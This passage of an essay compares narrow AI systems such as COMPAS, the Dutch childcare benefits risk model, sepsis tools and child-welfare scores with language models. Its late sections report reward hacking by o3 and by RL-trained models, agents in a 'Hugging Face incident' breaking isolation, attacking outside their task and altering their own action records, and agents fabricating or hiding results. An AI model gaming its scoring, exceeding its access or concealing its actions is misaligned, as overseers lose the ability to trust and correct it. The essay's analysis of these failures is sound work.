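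Randomised trials suggest a smaller benefit from vasopressin. *ABC'S of AI*, which assesses the study for clinicians, cites a combined estimate that drugs of this type reduce the risk of death by 5%, with a confidence interval from a 13% reduction to a 4% increase. It advises caution because the study found more benefit than expected, though it notes that timing may explain some of the difference. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care doctor quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, said the study does not show that RL makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

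*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes VASSPR, a randomised trial of when to start vasopressin. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternate between two rules in random order. One recommends starting vasopressin when the patient is on a low dose of other vasopressors, and the other recommends starting it when that dose is four times as high. The main outcome is death within 28 days. Fewer deaths with the earlier start would support the learned policy's general advice. Testing whether its hour-by-hour recommendations are better than a simple dose threshold would take a separate trial.

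## Risk scores for people: COMPAS and the Dutch childcare benefits system

Courts and government agencies use narrow predictive systems to help decide whom to release or investigate. In the United States, a commercial system called COMPAS scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In the Netherlands, the tax authority used a risk classification model to pick out childcare benefit applications that might contain errors. A high score from either system can lead to a person losing their liberty or income, even if the score is correct, whereas a correct sepsis alert helps the patient.

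### What COMPAS predicts

Northpointe, now called Equivant, developed COMPAS. COMPAS scores come from 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. The questions do not cover race, but they do cover education and whether the defendant has a job. ProPublica reports that Northpointe does not publish how it calculates the scores, so defendants cannot check their own.

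COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County in Florida uses the scores mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) lists nine states where judges received such risk assessments at sentencing.

COMPAS's main score is meant to predict whether a person will commit a new offence within two years. No record contains every offence, so Northpointe and the researchers who test COMPAS count new arrests or charges instead. This proxy label also depends on what the police do. Suppose that in two districts, 40% of released defendants reoffend. Police patrol the first district heavily and arrest half of the reoffenders, while in the second they arrest 30%, so the rearrest rates are 20% and 12%. A model that predicts rearrest correctly in both districts will give higher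 scores in the first, even though defendants there are no more likely to reoffend.

### ProPublica's analysis

The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that its reporters kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them with court records by name and date of birth. They checked 400 matches and found 3.75% of them wrong. For the main comparison they used 7,214 people and treated a medium or high score as a prediction of rearrest. Their counts give these rates:

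| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Medium or high score | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among people who were not rearrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among people who were rearrested, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low score. ProPublica concluded that the system was biased.

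Northpointe disputed this, replying that the scores were equally predictive for both groups, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend. The last row of ProPublica's table largely supports this claim.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in ProPublica's sample. ProPublica had left out people with less than two years of records, but only if they had no new arrest, so the sample contained too many reoffenders. Correcting this lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45% to 36%, and the predictive values fall with it. The false positive and false negative rates hardly change, so the dispute remains.

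### Why the scores could not satisfy both sides

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that both sides' demands generally conflict. Let *p* be the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend, and PPV the positive predictive value. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the number of false flags by the number of people who do not reoffend gives

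$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{sensitivity}$$

If two groups have the same predictive value and the same sensitivity but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Here are two invented groups of 1,000 people, with a sensitivity of 60% in both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
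| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500, or 40% | 120 of 700, or 17% |

A court could equalise the false positive rates by wrongly flagging 280 people in group B, but the predictive value there would drop to 39%. If it instead required a predictive value of 60% in both groups and lowered group A's false positive rate to 17%, it would miss far more reoffenders in group A, flagging only 26% of them compared with 60% in group B.

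Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores without a threshold, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). If a score is calibrated within a group, the group's average score equals its base rate. Let *x* be the average score of the people who reoffend and *y* the average score of those who do not. Then

$$p\,x + (1-p)\,y = p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad y = \frac{p\,(1-x)}{1-p}$$

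With *x* = 0.6 in both groups, *y* is 0.4 at a base rate of 50% and 0.17 at a base rate of 30%. People who would not reoffend therefore get higher scores in the group with the higher base rate. The only exceptions are equal base rates and perfect prediction, where *x* is 1 and *y* is 0.

The gap that ProPublica found therefore does not prove that Northpointe built its model badly. Better prediction would narrow the gap. If predictive value and sensitivity were both 80% in the invented groups, the false positive rates would be 20% and 9%. Equal predictive value does not prove that COMPAS is fair, either. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, that bias is already in the recorded base rates and in every measure that uses them.

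The two measures also reflect different people's concerns, and there is no mathematical way to decide whose concern matters more. A judge looking at a high score wants to know how many people with that score reoffend, while a defendant who would not reoffend wants to know how likely he is to get a high score anyway.

### Could untrained people do as well?

In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS's predictions with those of 400 people recruited online. Each person read short descriptions of 50 Broward County defendants and predicted whether they would reoffend. The descriptions gave age, sex, charge and criminal record but not race. The majority view of 20 people on each defendant was right in 67% of cases, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A formula using only age and number of previous convictions did about as well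 as COMPAS.

Participants learned after every answer whether they were right, which judges rarely do. Zhiyuan Lin, Jongbin Jung, Sharad Goel and Jennifer Skeem repeated the experiment in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (2020) and got nearly the same result under the same conditions. But algorithms beat people on three other datasets, especially when the participants got no immediate feedback.

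The two-input formula is the more damaging result for COMPAS because it suggests that courts could get similar accuracy from a formula every defendant can read. The human predictions are less informative about judges, who see more information than a short description but seldom find out whether their forecasts were correct.

### The Dutch risk classification model

The Dutch state reimburses part of parents' childcare costs, from 33% for high incomes to 96% for low ones. It pays in advance and calculates the final amount later, so parents may have to return money. About 583,000 households were receiving the benefit in 2020, when the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) published its investigation, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*.

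The tax authority's benefits office used its model from April 2013 to November 2019. Staff trained it on thousands of applications that officials had already found correct or incorrect. Once a month, the model compared new applications and changes with those examples, using several dozen indicators such as income, debts, number of children and the distance between home and childcare. It gave each application a score between 0 and 1. The finance ministry told parliament in a letter that the average score was 0.05 and that over 90% of applications scored below 0.2 (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021).

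Officials checked the applications with the highest scores by hand. According to the data protection authority's report, they checked the top 100 each month, but the ministry says the number depended on how many staff were available.

One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Not having it raised the score, though not enough to produce a high score by itself. According to the ministry, the office included the indicator because a criminal group had recently claimed benefits in the names of Bulgarians, and because staff found more mistakes in applications from people without Dutch nationality.

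The data protection authority found that the model did not penalise dual nationality, although accounts of the scandal often say it did. The model counted anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch. The office also committed a separate violation by keeping outdated records of second nationalities. It held these for over 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020).

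Staff retrained the model with the results of the checks it had triggered, along with some randomly selected applications. Retraining a model on checks it triggered can entrench a bias, because officials find mistakes only in the applications they check. But the effect of nationality shrank as the model received more examples of correct applications from people without Dutch nationality. The office removed the nationality indicator from the childcare model in October 2018, after the indicator lost its predictive value.

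### What officials and the law added

The officials who checked an application did not know its score or why it had been selected. If they saw a problem, they asked the parents for documents. The ministry admits that the office sometimes recorded these documents badly and then wrongly cut the benefit. New applicants could wait months for their first payment. The ministry says that existing recipients kept their old amount and waited only for any increase. By contrast, Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) says that the office suspended payments and often refused to tell parents what was wrong.

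The ruinous losses came from the "all-or-nothing" approach to repayment. Parents could lose the entire benefit over a missing signature or a small shortfall in their own contribution. In a hypothetical case, a mother has childcare costs of €15,000. The state has paid 96% (€14,400), and she should have paid the other €600 but can prove only €500. She would owe €14,400 under the all-or-nothing approach, but €96 if the state reimbursed 96% of the costs she could prove.

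Parents whom officials had marked as fraudsters and who owed more than €3,000 automatically received the further label "deliberate intent or gross negligence". The label barred them from repaying in instalments, and nobody checked whether it was true. Amnesty International adds that the tax authority had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover its fraud detection costs, which gave it a reason to demand repayment whether or not the accusation was correct.

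Parliament could have foreseen some of this. In 2004, the Council of State, which advises on legislation, recommended a hardship clause letting officials depart from the rules in distressing cases. The cabinet refused because the office would have to process benefits mechanically, and exceptions would slow it down. *Ongekend onrecht* (Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag, 2020), a parliamentary committee's report, blames the legislature, the ministries and the administrative courts. The courts upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019, although the law did not clearly require it. In a speech on the results of a later parliamentary inquiry, van Nispen (2024) also criticised the lack of a hardship clause and the unclear article of law behind the approach.

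### Separating the score from the rules

By mid-2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims, and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000 in compensation, according to Amnesty International. Families had lost their homes, jobs and marriages. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

These totals cover everyone who reported harm from the benefits system, not only people the model had selected. If officials had checked 100 applications every month, they would have checked about 8,000 while the model was in use, fewer than a fifth of the number of parents who came forward. This estimate is very rough because the number checked each month varied.

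A special team that investigated childcare agencies for organised fraud brought other families to the office's attention. The national ombudsman's 2017 report, which described the harsh treatment of 232 families, concerned one of these investigations. The parliamentary committee criticised the practice of treating parents as a group, which risked punishing honest ones. The team also searched for applicants by nationality, which did not require the risk model.

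An invented example shows how the two harms combine. Suppose there are two groups of 10,000 parents, and the office checks 5% of the first and 1% of the second. If it finds a small mistake in a tenth of the applications it checks, 50 parents in the first group and 10 in the second have to repay money. With the numbers above, each owes €96 under a proportional rule and €14,400 under the all-or-nothing approach. The selection makes parents in the first group five times as likely to owe anything, and the all-or-nothing approach makes each debt 150 times as large.

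Removing the nationality indicator would therefore have spread the harm more evenly without making it less severe for each family. A fairer repayment rule would have prevented most of the financial ruin but not the discrimination. The model also concentrated checks on the people whom a mistake would hurt most. The ministry found that single parents, people without Dutch nationality and families with incomes under €20,000 were overrepresented among the 1,000 highest scores. This is partly because low earners receive the largest benefits, but the ministry could not rule out bias.

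The data protection authority ruled that the nationality indicator was unlawful and discriminatory, because the benefits office could have used less intrusive information. It reached the same conclusion about the office's use of nationality to search for organised fraud. In July 2017, the tax authority had told the data protection authority that nationality played no part in selecting applicants for extra checks. The head of the benefits office corrected this only in April 2019.

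The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister €2.75 million in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021). DutchNews' *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022) reports that the authority imposed another fine of €3.7 million over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The campaign group Bits of Freedom's *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025) says the authority still doubts whether many of the tax office's current algorithms comply with privacy law.

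### How officials use scores

Agencies often defend a risk score by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, but how much protection this offers depends on what that person does with the score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams of caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, decided whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect.

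The transcripts cover 207 reports. The county randomly assigned some of them to teams that could see a risk score. The score, from 1 to 20, rated the risk that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. The teams looked at the score only after discussing the case. They welcomed scores that confirmed their view and ignored those in the middle of the range, which one caseworker called "useless". When a score contradicted their view, they usually explained why it must be wrong. A high score changed only two decisions, both from closing a case to taking further action.

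Some of their objections were sound. The score used records of past contact with the authorities and left out the new report, so it could not reflect a fresh injury. Saxena, Maharaj and Guha (2024) describe a similar criticism from researchers, that risk assessments oversimplify complicated cases and leave out the detail in caseworkers' notes. But the caseworkers also misunderstood the score. Some assumed it included the parents' criminal records, which it did not. They discussed only the number from 1 to 20, although the screen also showed the predicted percentage. Even at the top score of 20, only 35% of children were expected to be removed.

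The study covers one county soon after the tool's introduction, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them. A larger experiment found a clearer effect. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) evaluated 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. When supervisors saw a score, they placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and arranged more services for them, with little change for other children. Later reports of maltreatment fell, which is encouraging, though reports are a proxy for harm. The paper found no evidence of wider racial gaps.

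Studies of many counties are harder to interpret. *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024) found that confirmed cases of maltreatment fell by about 1% in 121 counties that adopted such tools, mainly among lower-risk, Black and Hispanic children. The working paper *Routinized Deference* (2025) also found that a smaller share of investigations confirmed maltreatment, but interprets this as a loss of skill among officials who defer to the score under time pressure. A lower confirmation rate alone does not show whether officials made fewer unjustified findings or missed more abuse.

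Officials also differ in how they use scores. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found that senior workers on a child abuse hotline were far more likely than junior colleagues to send a case with the same score for investigation. The Dutch office avoided such differences by hiding the scores from its officials. This prevented them from deferring to the scores, but also from noticing that nationality had helped to select a family.

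### The case against predictive decisions, and the reply

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan examine systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make decisions about that person based on the prediction. They argue that many such decisions are illegitimate. They describe seven recurring flaws that undermine developers' usual claims that these systems are accurate, fair and efficient, and argue that developers should have to show that their system avoids these flaws.

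Several of the flaws appear in the two cases. Arrests are a poor measure of crime. A person's future is hard to predict, as the 65% accuracy of COMPAS suggests. Error rates differ between groups, and people cannot contest a score without knowing its basis. Distribution shift can also make a system less accurate, and people may change their behaviour to get a better score.

A good prediction need not lead to a good decision, and this remaining flaw is the hardest to fix with more data. A forecast that a defendant will miss a court date does not show whether the judge should jail him or send him a reminder. The judge needs to know how each option would change the outcome, which a model trained only to predict missed court dates does not estimate.

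Defenders of risk scores reply that somebody has to decide, and that people may decide worse without the scores. Their best evidence comes from bail decisions. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues studied defendants in New York City. Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers used the fact that cases reach judges more or less at random and that some judges release many more people than others. The defendants released by lenient judges provided evidence about similar people whom stricter judges had jailed.

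In their simulation, releasing defendants with the lowest predicted risk first cut failures by up to 25% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 42% with no more failures. A "failure" meant mainly a missed court appearance, which courts record much more reliably than crime. The judges had also released many defendants whom the model rated as very risky, so they were not simply stricter than the model.

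The gains depend on judges following the ranking. Megan Stevenson's study of Kentucky, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), found that a law requiring judges to consider a risk score produced only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges went back to their old habits. The New York result is good evidence that judges make avoidable mistakes, but much weaker evidence that giving them a score will correct those mistakes.

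The reply is strongest for decisions like bail, where a judge must make some forecast about every defendant. The Dutch benefits office could instead have chosen applications to check at random. Random checks would probably have found fewer mistakes per official, but the office would not have checked parents more often for being poor or foreign.

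## What the cases share and how the risks differ from those of language models

In most of these cases, from Deep Space 1 to the Dutch benefits office, the part of the system that planned, learned or predicted worked as designed. The fault lay in what its designers had given it to work with, the software around it, or the institution that used it.

| Case | What was wrong | Who could have noticed | What limited the harm |
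|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Space 1 | Software: a timing error in the program that carried out the plan | Anyone who ran a model checker on that code | The ground team could disable Remote Agent with one command |
| Collision over the Potomac | Institution: airspace design and oversight; an altitude limit also kept TCAS II from giving an instruction | The FAA and the Army | Nothing; 67 people died |
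| Uber, Tempe | Software and institution: the car discarded the woman's earlier positions, and Uber supervised its drivers poorly | Uber, whose drivers routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks | Nothing; the safety driver was looking down |
| Cruise, San Francisco | Software and map: a wrong position for the woman and a mislabelled lane edge | An attentive driver, but the car had none | The car stopped because of a supposed wheel fault |
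| Boat race | Reward: points for targets instead of progress | Anyone who watched a race | It was a game |
| CoinRun | Training levels: the coin was always at the end | Researchers who moved the coin | It was a game |
| KataGo | Training data: hardly any ring positions | An opponent looking for weaknesses | It was a game |
| Cooling trial (BCOOLER) | Training data: old records in which many settings never changed | Engineers who knew how chillers behave, and who did notice | Fixed limits and a conventional backup controller |
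| DIII-D fusion reactor | Training environment: no minimum beam power | The operators who set that minimum | It was a research machine |
| Epic Sepsis Model, first version | Label and population | Hospitals that tested it on their own patients | Doctors kept making their own diagnoses |
| AI Clinician | Evaluation: sicker patients receive different treatment | Researchers who compared it with simple policies | Its developers did not release it for treating patients |
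| COMPAS | Label: arrests in place of crimes | Anyone with the scores and the court records | Judges can disregard a score |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Institution and model: the all-or-nothing repayment rule, and nationality as an indicator | The Council of State, which asked for a hardship clause in 2004 | Little, until the courts changed course in 2019 |

In at least five of these cases, the usual measure of performance looked good despite the fault. The boat had a high score, the CoinRun agents completed their levels, BCOOLER's first networks had low prediction errors, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was close to 100%, and Epic reported respectable figures for its model. People found the faults through other checks, such as moving the coin or comparing the system's behavior with what an engineer knew about chillers.

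The severity of the harm depended little on how advanced the technique was. KataGo is a far more sophisticated program than the Dutch risk model, but its defeats hurt nobody. The table can't show how often each kind of fault occurs, because the cases come from unusually thorough investigations or from researchers who set out to find a failure.

### Inputs, actions and the definition of success

BCOOLER read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, and the neural networks for unmanned aircraft choose among five options. A language model accepts any text, and often images, and can output an essay, a program or a command to another computer. If it builds text from 50,000 word fragments, a reply of only 20 fragments has about 10⁹⁴ possible forms. Researchers could prove that a small network never outputs "clear of conflict" in a given range of situations, but nobody can write down the range of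 all harmful replies, let alone check it.

Wang and Barocas argue that this breadth also leaves regulators without a common set of risks to address. Predictive systems for hiring, lending and housing all inform decisions about people, so they raise similar concerns about fairness and explanation. A language model may write a children's story, a legal brief or a computer program, and each has its own risks. Those uses share mostly technical features, such as the amount of computing behind the model, which are a poor guide to any particular harm. The contrast is weaker when planners and controllers are included, because a collision avoidance system and a bail score are both narrow but have almost no risks in common.

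Narrow systems also have a stated definition of success, such as energy used or patients alive after 90 days, which makes failure easier to measure if the definition is right. Developers of language models often rely on people's judgements of which answer is better, and people can prefer a persuasive answer to a correct one.

### Testing before use

Wang and Barocas argue that predictive systems are easier to test than language models because each has a specific task. This makes evaluation targeted, because evaluators measure the same goal the system was trained for. Evaluation is also well-scoped, because evaluators know what inputs the system will receive and what it is for, and reproducible, because different teams using the same data and metrics get the same figures.

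A language model has no such task, so evaluators test it with questions meant to reveal general abilities such as reasoning. Those questions are often very unlike the work people later give the model, and a different prompt or some fine-tuning can change its behaviour considerably.

The cases best support the claim about reproducibility. Michigan's researchers could test Epic's model, and ProPublica could test COMPAS without knowing its formula, because each system gives one number for one outcome. When a critic found a mistake in ProPublica's sample, he could correct it and recalculate the rates.

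But different teams can reproduce the same error. Suppose 100 patients in a test set have sepsis and doctors recognise only 70 of them, so the records list the other 30 as not having it. A model that flags exactly those 70 has a measured sensitivity of 100%, no matter how many teams repeat the test. Its true sensitivity is 70%, and it misses the same 30 patients the doctors missed.

A fixed list of inputs doesn't fully define a system's scope, because it doesn't describe the population the inputs come from. Epic's model had such a list and a clear purpose, but it did much worse at Michigan, where the patients and the definition of sepsis were different, than in Epic's own figures. Michigan's results appeared three years after Epic released the model. Wang and Barocas acknowledge that predictive systems are still difficult to evaluate in practice, so these cases don't refute their argument.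 The cases do suggest that a narrow task makes errors measurable but doesn't make the developer likely to measure them.

The argument only partly applies to systems that choose actions. The AI Clinician had a clear target, survival, and other teams could rerun its evaluation, but the held-out records didn't show how patients would have fared on doses they weren't given. KataGo's target is even clearer, yet the positions that defeat it almost never arise in ordinary play. ACAS X comes closest to the ideal because it has an agreed measure of risk and a statistical model of air traffic. Even so, two sets of studies gave very different estimates of how much safer it is than TCAS II.

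### Language models that exploit their scoring

Language models trained with RL exploit flawed scoring much as the boat agent did. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. In one test, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation. Instead of doing the calculation, its code looked up and returned the correct answer that the scoring program had already worked out.

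METR found such cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on one collection of tasks, and it was more than 43 times as common on another, which implies a rate of about 30%. For the second collection, o3 could read the whole scoring program, which may have made the flaws easier to find, but those tasks may also have been harder.

The boat agent had no information about races, so it could not have recognised that its designers wanted it to finish. METR argues that this explanation no longer applies to language models. After one of the cheating runs, METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. These answers are weak evidence about what o3 had represented while it was writing the code, because a question can prompt a judgement that played no part earlier, but they do show that o3 had the information needed to recognise the problem. On another task,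 instructions not to cheat made almost no difference.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested whether RL causes this behaviour. The researchers built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users don't want. In one, the model is a customer service agent that must send every customer a link for rating its work. The researchers measure how much more often it leaves out the link for a hostile customer than for a friendly one. In another, the model must complete a list of tasks, but the file describing one task is empty, and a loose automatic check will accept an invented answer.

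They compared four models with versions that had further RL training for reasoning. In all four comparisons, the version with more RL exploited the scoring more often, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others, which makes sense because much of the RL training used mathematics and programming problems. Some of the increase probably reflects greater skill, since models without the extra training sometimes made too little progress on a complicated task to cheat.

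Forbidding a specific exploit substantially reduced its use in these experiments but did not eliminate it. METR's more general instructions had hardly any effect on o3. The two results are compatible because the models and tasks differ, and a specific prohibition may work better than a general one.

RL thus brings the boat's problem to language models, whose broad knowledge helps them find flaws in the scoring faster. An agent that picks randomly among ten actions at each step would find a particular ten-step sequence about once in ten billion attempts. The boat probably needed fewer attempts than that to find its lagoon because every target on the way earned points. But a model that can read the scoring program may write a working exploit on its first attempt.

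The behaviour can also spread to new tasks. METR points out that o3 received no reward for its scores in these tests, so it was presumably repeating what had earned reward in training. Similarly, the CoinRun agents kept running to the right after the coin had moved.

### Tool access and the Hugging Face incident

The tools an agent can use determine how far an exploit can reach. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a test of hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

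Many of the agents had received tasks that were, by mistake, impossible to solve as intended. They looked for another way to get a passing score, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring program worked. The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assigned task.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI tools to read the records, and agreed that OpenAI could remove non-public information, so some details may change. But the basic flaw is the same as in the boat race, where an agent could seek a higher score without doing the task its designers intended. The boat could only steer around a simulated lagoon, whereas these agents could run programs and reach other computers.

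### Marcus's claim about specialised systems

In *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, argues that developers should use specialised systems more often. He cites studies in which generative systems deceived their operators or attempted blackmail. He writes that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and Waymo's driving software "won't misbehave that way because their operating parameters are much narrower".

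To deceive an overseer strategically, a system needs some representation of what the overseer believes and an action that could change that belief. Epic's first sepsis model has neither, since it only outputs a number. KataGo predicts only its opponent's moves on the board, not what the opponent believes.

Language model agents have both. The Decoder describes a report of 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. In some, the agents fabricated results or tried to hide what they had done. In the Hugging Face incident, agents worked on ways to alter the records of their own actions. According to METR, they wrongly believed the scoring program would read those records.

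Marcus's claim applies much less well to systems that exploit a flawed objective. Two systems did this without needing any idea of what people wanted. The boat agent did the wrong thing despite its very narrow operating parameters, and BCOOLER learned to save energy by exploiting a difference between two temperature sensors.

A narrow system can defeat a check without representing it as a check. If the instability predictor used to train Seo's fusion controller had a blind spot, training would have pushed the controller towards it. METR likewise worries that penalising a language model whenever a monitor catches it cheating also encourages cheating that the monitor misses. It prefers to use the monitor to find flaws in the scoring and then fix them. Engineers could apply the same advice to a cooling plant.

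Some of the narrow cases involved concealment by people rather than by the systems. Cruise employees and the Dutch tax authority both left regulators with a wrong or incomplete account. Replacing a language model with a specialised one does not protect against concealment by people.

Marcus (2026) puts more weight on determinism in a later post, *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*. He writes that classical AI follows instructions consistently, while language models are probabilistic and make unpredictable errors. He adds that no search, recommendation or route engine has ever hacked a website or escaped from an isolated test environment on its own.

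The observation about route engines seems right, but determinism is a poor explanation for it. A route engine can only output a route, so it would still be unable to hack a website if it chose routes at random. A deterministic program can also be wrong. An ambulance planner with the wrong driving times will return the same bad route every time. An operator can make a language model's output largely repeatable too, by always taking the most probable next token, and the model could then exploit the same flaw on every run.

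Waymo is also a weak example for Marcus, because its software includes a model trained with the help of Google's Gemini and its cars have illegally passed stopped school buses. The cars are narrow mainly in what they can do, which is steer, accelerate and brake. Marcus's earlier explanation, narrow operating parameters, is therefore better, and it supports his practical advice. An organisation that needs only a sepsis score, for example, has no reason to install a system that can also send emails.

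### Misuse of narrow scientific models

An outsider who gets hold of a sepsis model can do little harm with it, but the outputs of scientific models can themselves be dangerous. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that losing control of AI is a risk of general systems, but that narrow systems can also enable catastrophic misuse, because a malicious expert needs only a model that is very capable in one dangerous field.

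King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes how researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals changed their drug-discovery software to favour molecules predicted to be toxic instead of penalising them. They did this while preparing a talk for an arms control conference. Within hours, the software had generated thousands of molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including some known weapons. The company made none of them. The researchers had spent decades using computers to improve health, and admitted that they had never before thought about the possibility of misuse.

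*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug design for cancer, points out that the demonstration showed how easily someone can redirect such software. Nobody made or tested the new molecules, so the demonstration did not show that they are toxic. The predictions of toxicity could be wrong, and an attacker would still have to produce the substance.

An optimiser searches for whatever its reward describes, which makes it easy to redirect and also makes a misspecified reward dangerous. The researchers here wrote the wrong reward on purpose, unlike the designers in the boat race, who did so by accident.

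Wang and Barocas treat catastrophic risk as a challenge of generative AI but not of predictive AI. The drug software is hard to place in either category because it generated new molecules, but for one purpose, and used a narrow prediction to rank them. It was dangerous because of the subject it covered and its ability to search, and it needed none of a language model's general abilities.

Language models and molecule generators need somewhat different safeguards. A language model may help people with less expertise and across many fields, but its provider can train it to refuse some requests and, if it runs on the provider's computers, can monitor it for suspicious use. A molecule generator cannot detect a harmful purpose, so developers must rely more on controlling who can use it. King's College London reports that the researchers recommended offering models through an online interface,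 with code and data available on request. They also proposed a hotline for reporting misuse to the authorities and better ethics training for science students. Such an interface need not prevent independent testing, since ProPublica tested COMPAS using only its scores and public records.

### Speed, scale and who can fix a fault

Some narrow systems act far too fast for a person to intervene. The controller on the TCV tokamak set its coil voltages 10,000 times a second, but it could damage only a single research reactor. The Dutch model ran once a month, and the harm associated with it built up over years because families had no effective way to challenge the decisions.

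The risk also depends on how many copies of a system are in use. Two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup truck within minutes of each other because both ran the same software. A fault in a widely used score can be much harder to notice. If it made each of 700 hospitals miss one extra sepsis case a month, few of them would notice, but the total would be 8,400 cases a year. Language model agents can also work together. METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face incident reached some milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others.

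Once a fault is found, someone must be able to correct it. Wang and Barocas describe a short supply chain for predictive systems, in which the developer and user often build the system together and can both foresee the harm it might do. A language model's developer, however, may be several companies away from its eventual use. Product liability law usually distinguishes a faulty component from a faulty product, but fine-tuning changes the component, and nobody can later separate the original model's contribution from the adaptation's.

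Uber fits the description of a short chain because it wrote the software, ran the cars and employed the drivers. It changed all three parts of its operation after the crash. Epic fits less well, because hospitals could choose a threshold but depended on Epic for a better model. The second version of the model adjusts to each hospital's own data, which makes it less obvious who is responsible for an error.

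Repairs can also be slow when the chain is short. The Dutch office could delete the nationality indicator on its own, but the repayment rule also depended on ministries, judges and parliament. Airlines were still not using ACAS Xa years after its standards were complete.

A provider that runs a language model on its own computers has an advantage here, because it can correct the model for every user at once. It cannot recall copies of a model whose weights it has published. Control over a model may also not be enough to remove a learned weakness. KataGo's developer had full control of the program but could not train away its vulnerability to the ring attack.

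### Differences of technique and differences of deployment

When Claude planned two drives for the Perseverance rover, engineers could check both routes first, so nobody had to trust its general reliability. A similar model with network access and no reviewer could do far more damage. Risk depends partly on the deployment, including whether the system is allowed to act, whether someone reviews its output first, how many copies are running and whether people can appeal its decisions. These features matter just as much for narrow systems. For example, a sepsis score that runs without alerting clinicians poses a different risk from a system that cuts benefits automatically.

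Other differences remain when the deployment stays the same. If a county replaced its child welfare score with a language model that read the same records and gave a score on the same scale of 1 to 20, the model would have the same problems with proxy labels and differing base rates, and its score might also change with the wording of a caseworker's notes. If someone connected the old scoring software to the internet in place of a language model agent, it could still only produce a number. A language model's broad knowledge, ability to use unfamiliar tools and capacity to represent an overseer come from the technique rather than from how it is deployed.

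Language models can exploit flawed rewards, as the boat agent and BCOOLER can, because all of these systems involve optimisation. What an exploit can damage depends on how the system is deployed.

Technique and deployment also influence each other. A hospital gains nothing by giving a sepsis score access to its email, but a language model becomes more useful with every tool it receives, so its users have a reason to keep granting it more access. Limits on that access are also harder to enforce than limits on a narrow system. BCOOLER's engineers could check each of its 12 settings before sending it to the plant. OpenAI meant to isolate its agents from one another, but they found a way to communicate that the company had not anticipated.

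## How safety research, standards and law have treated these systems

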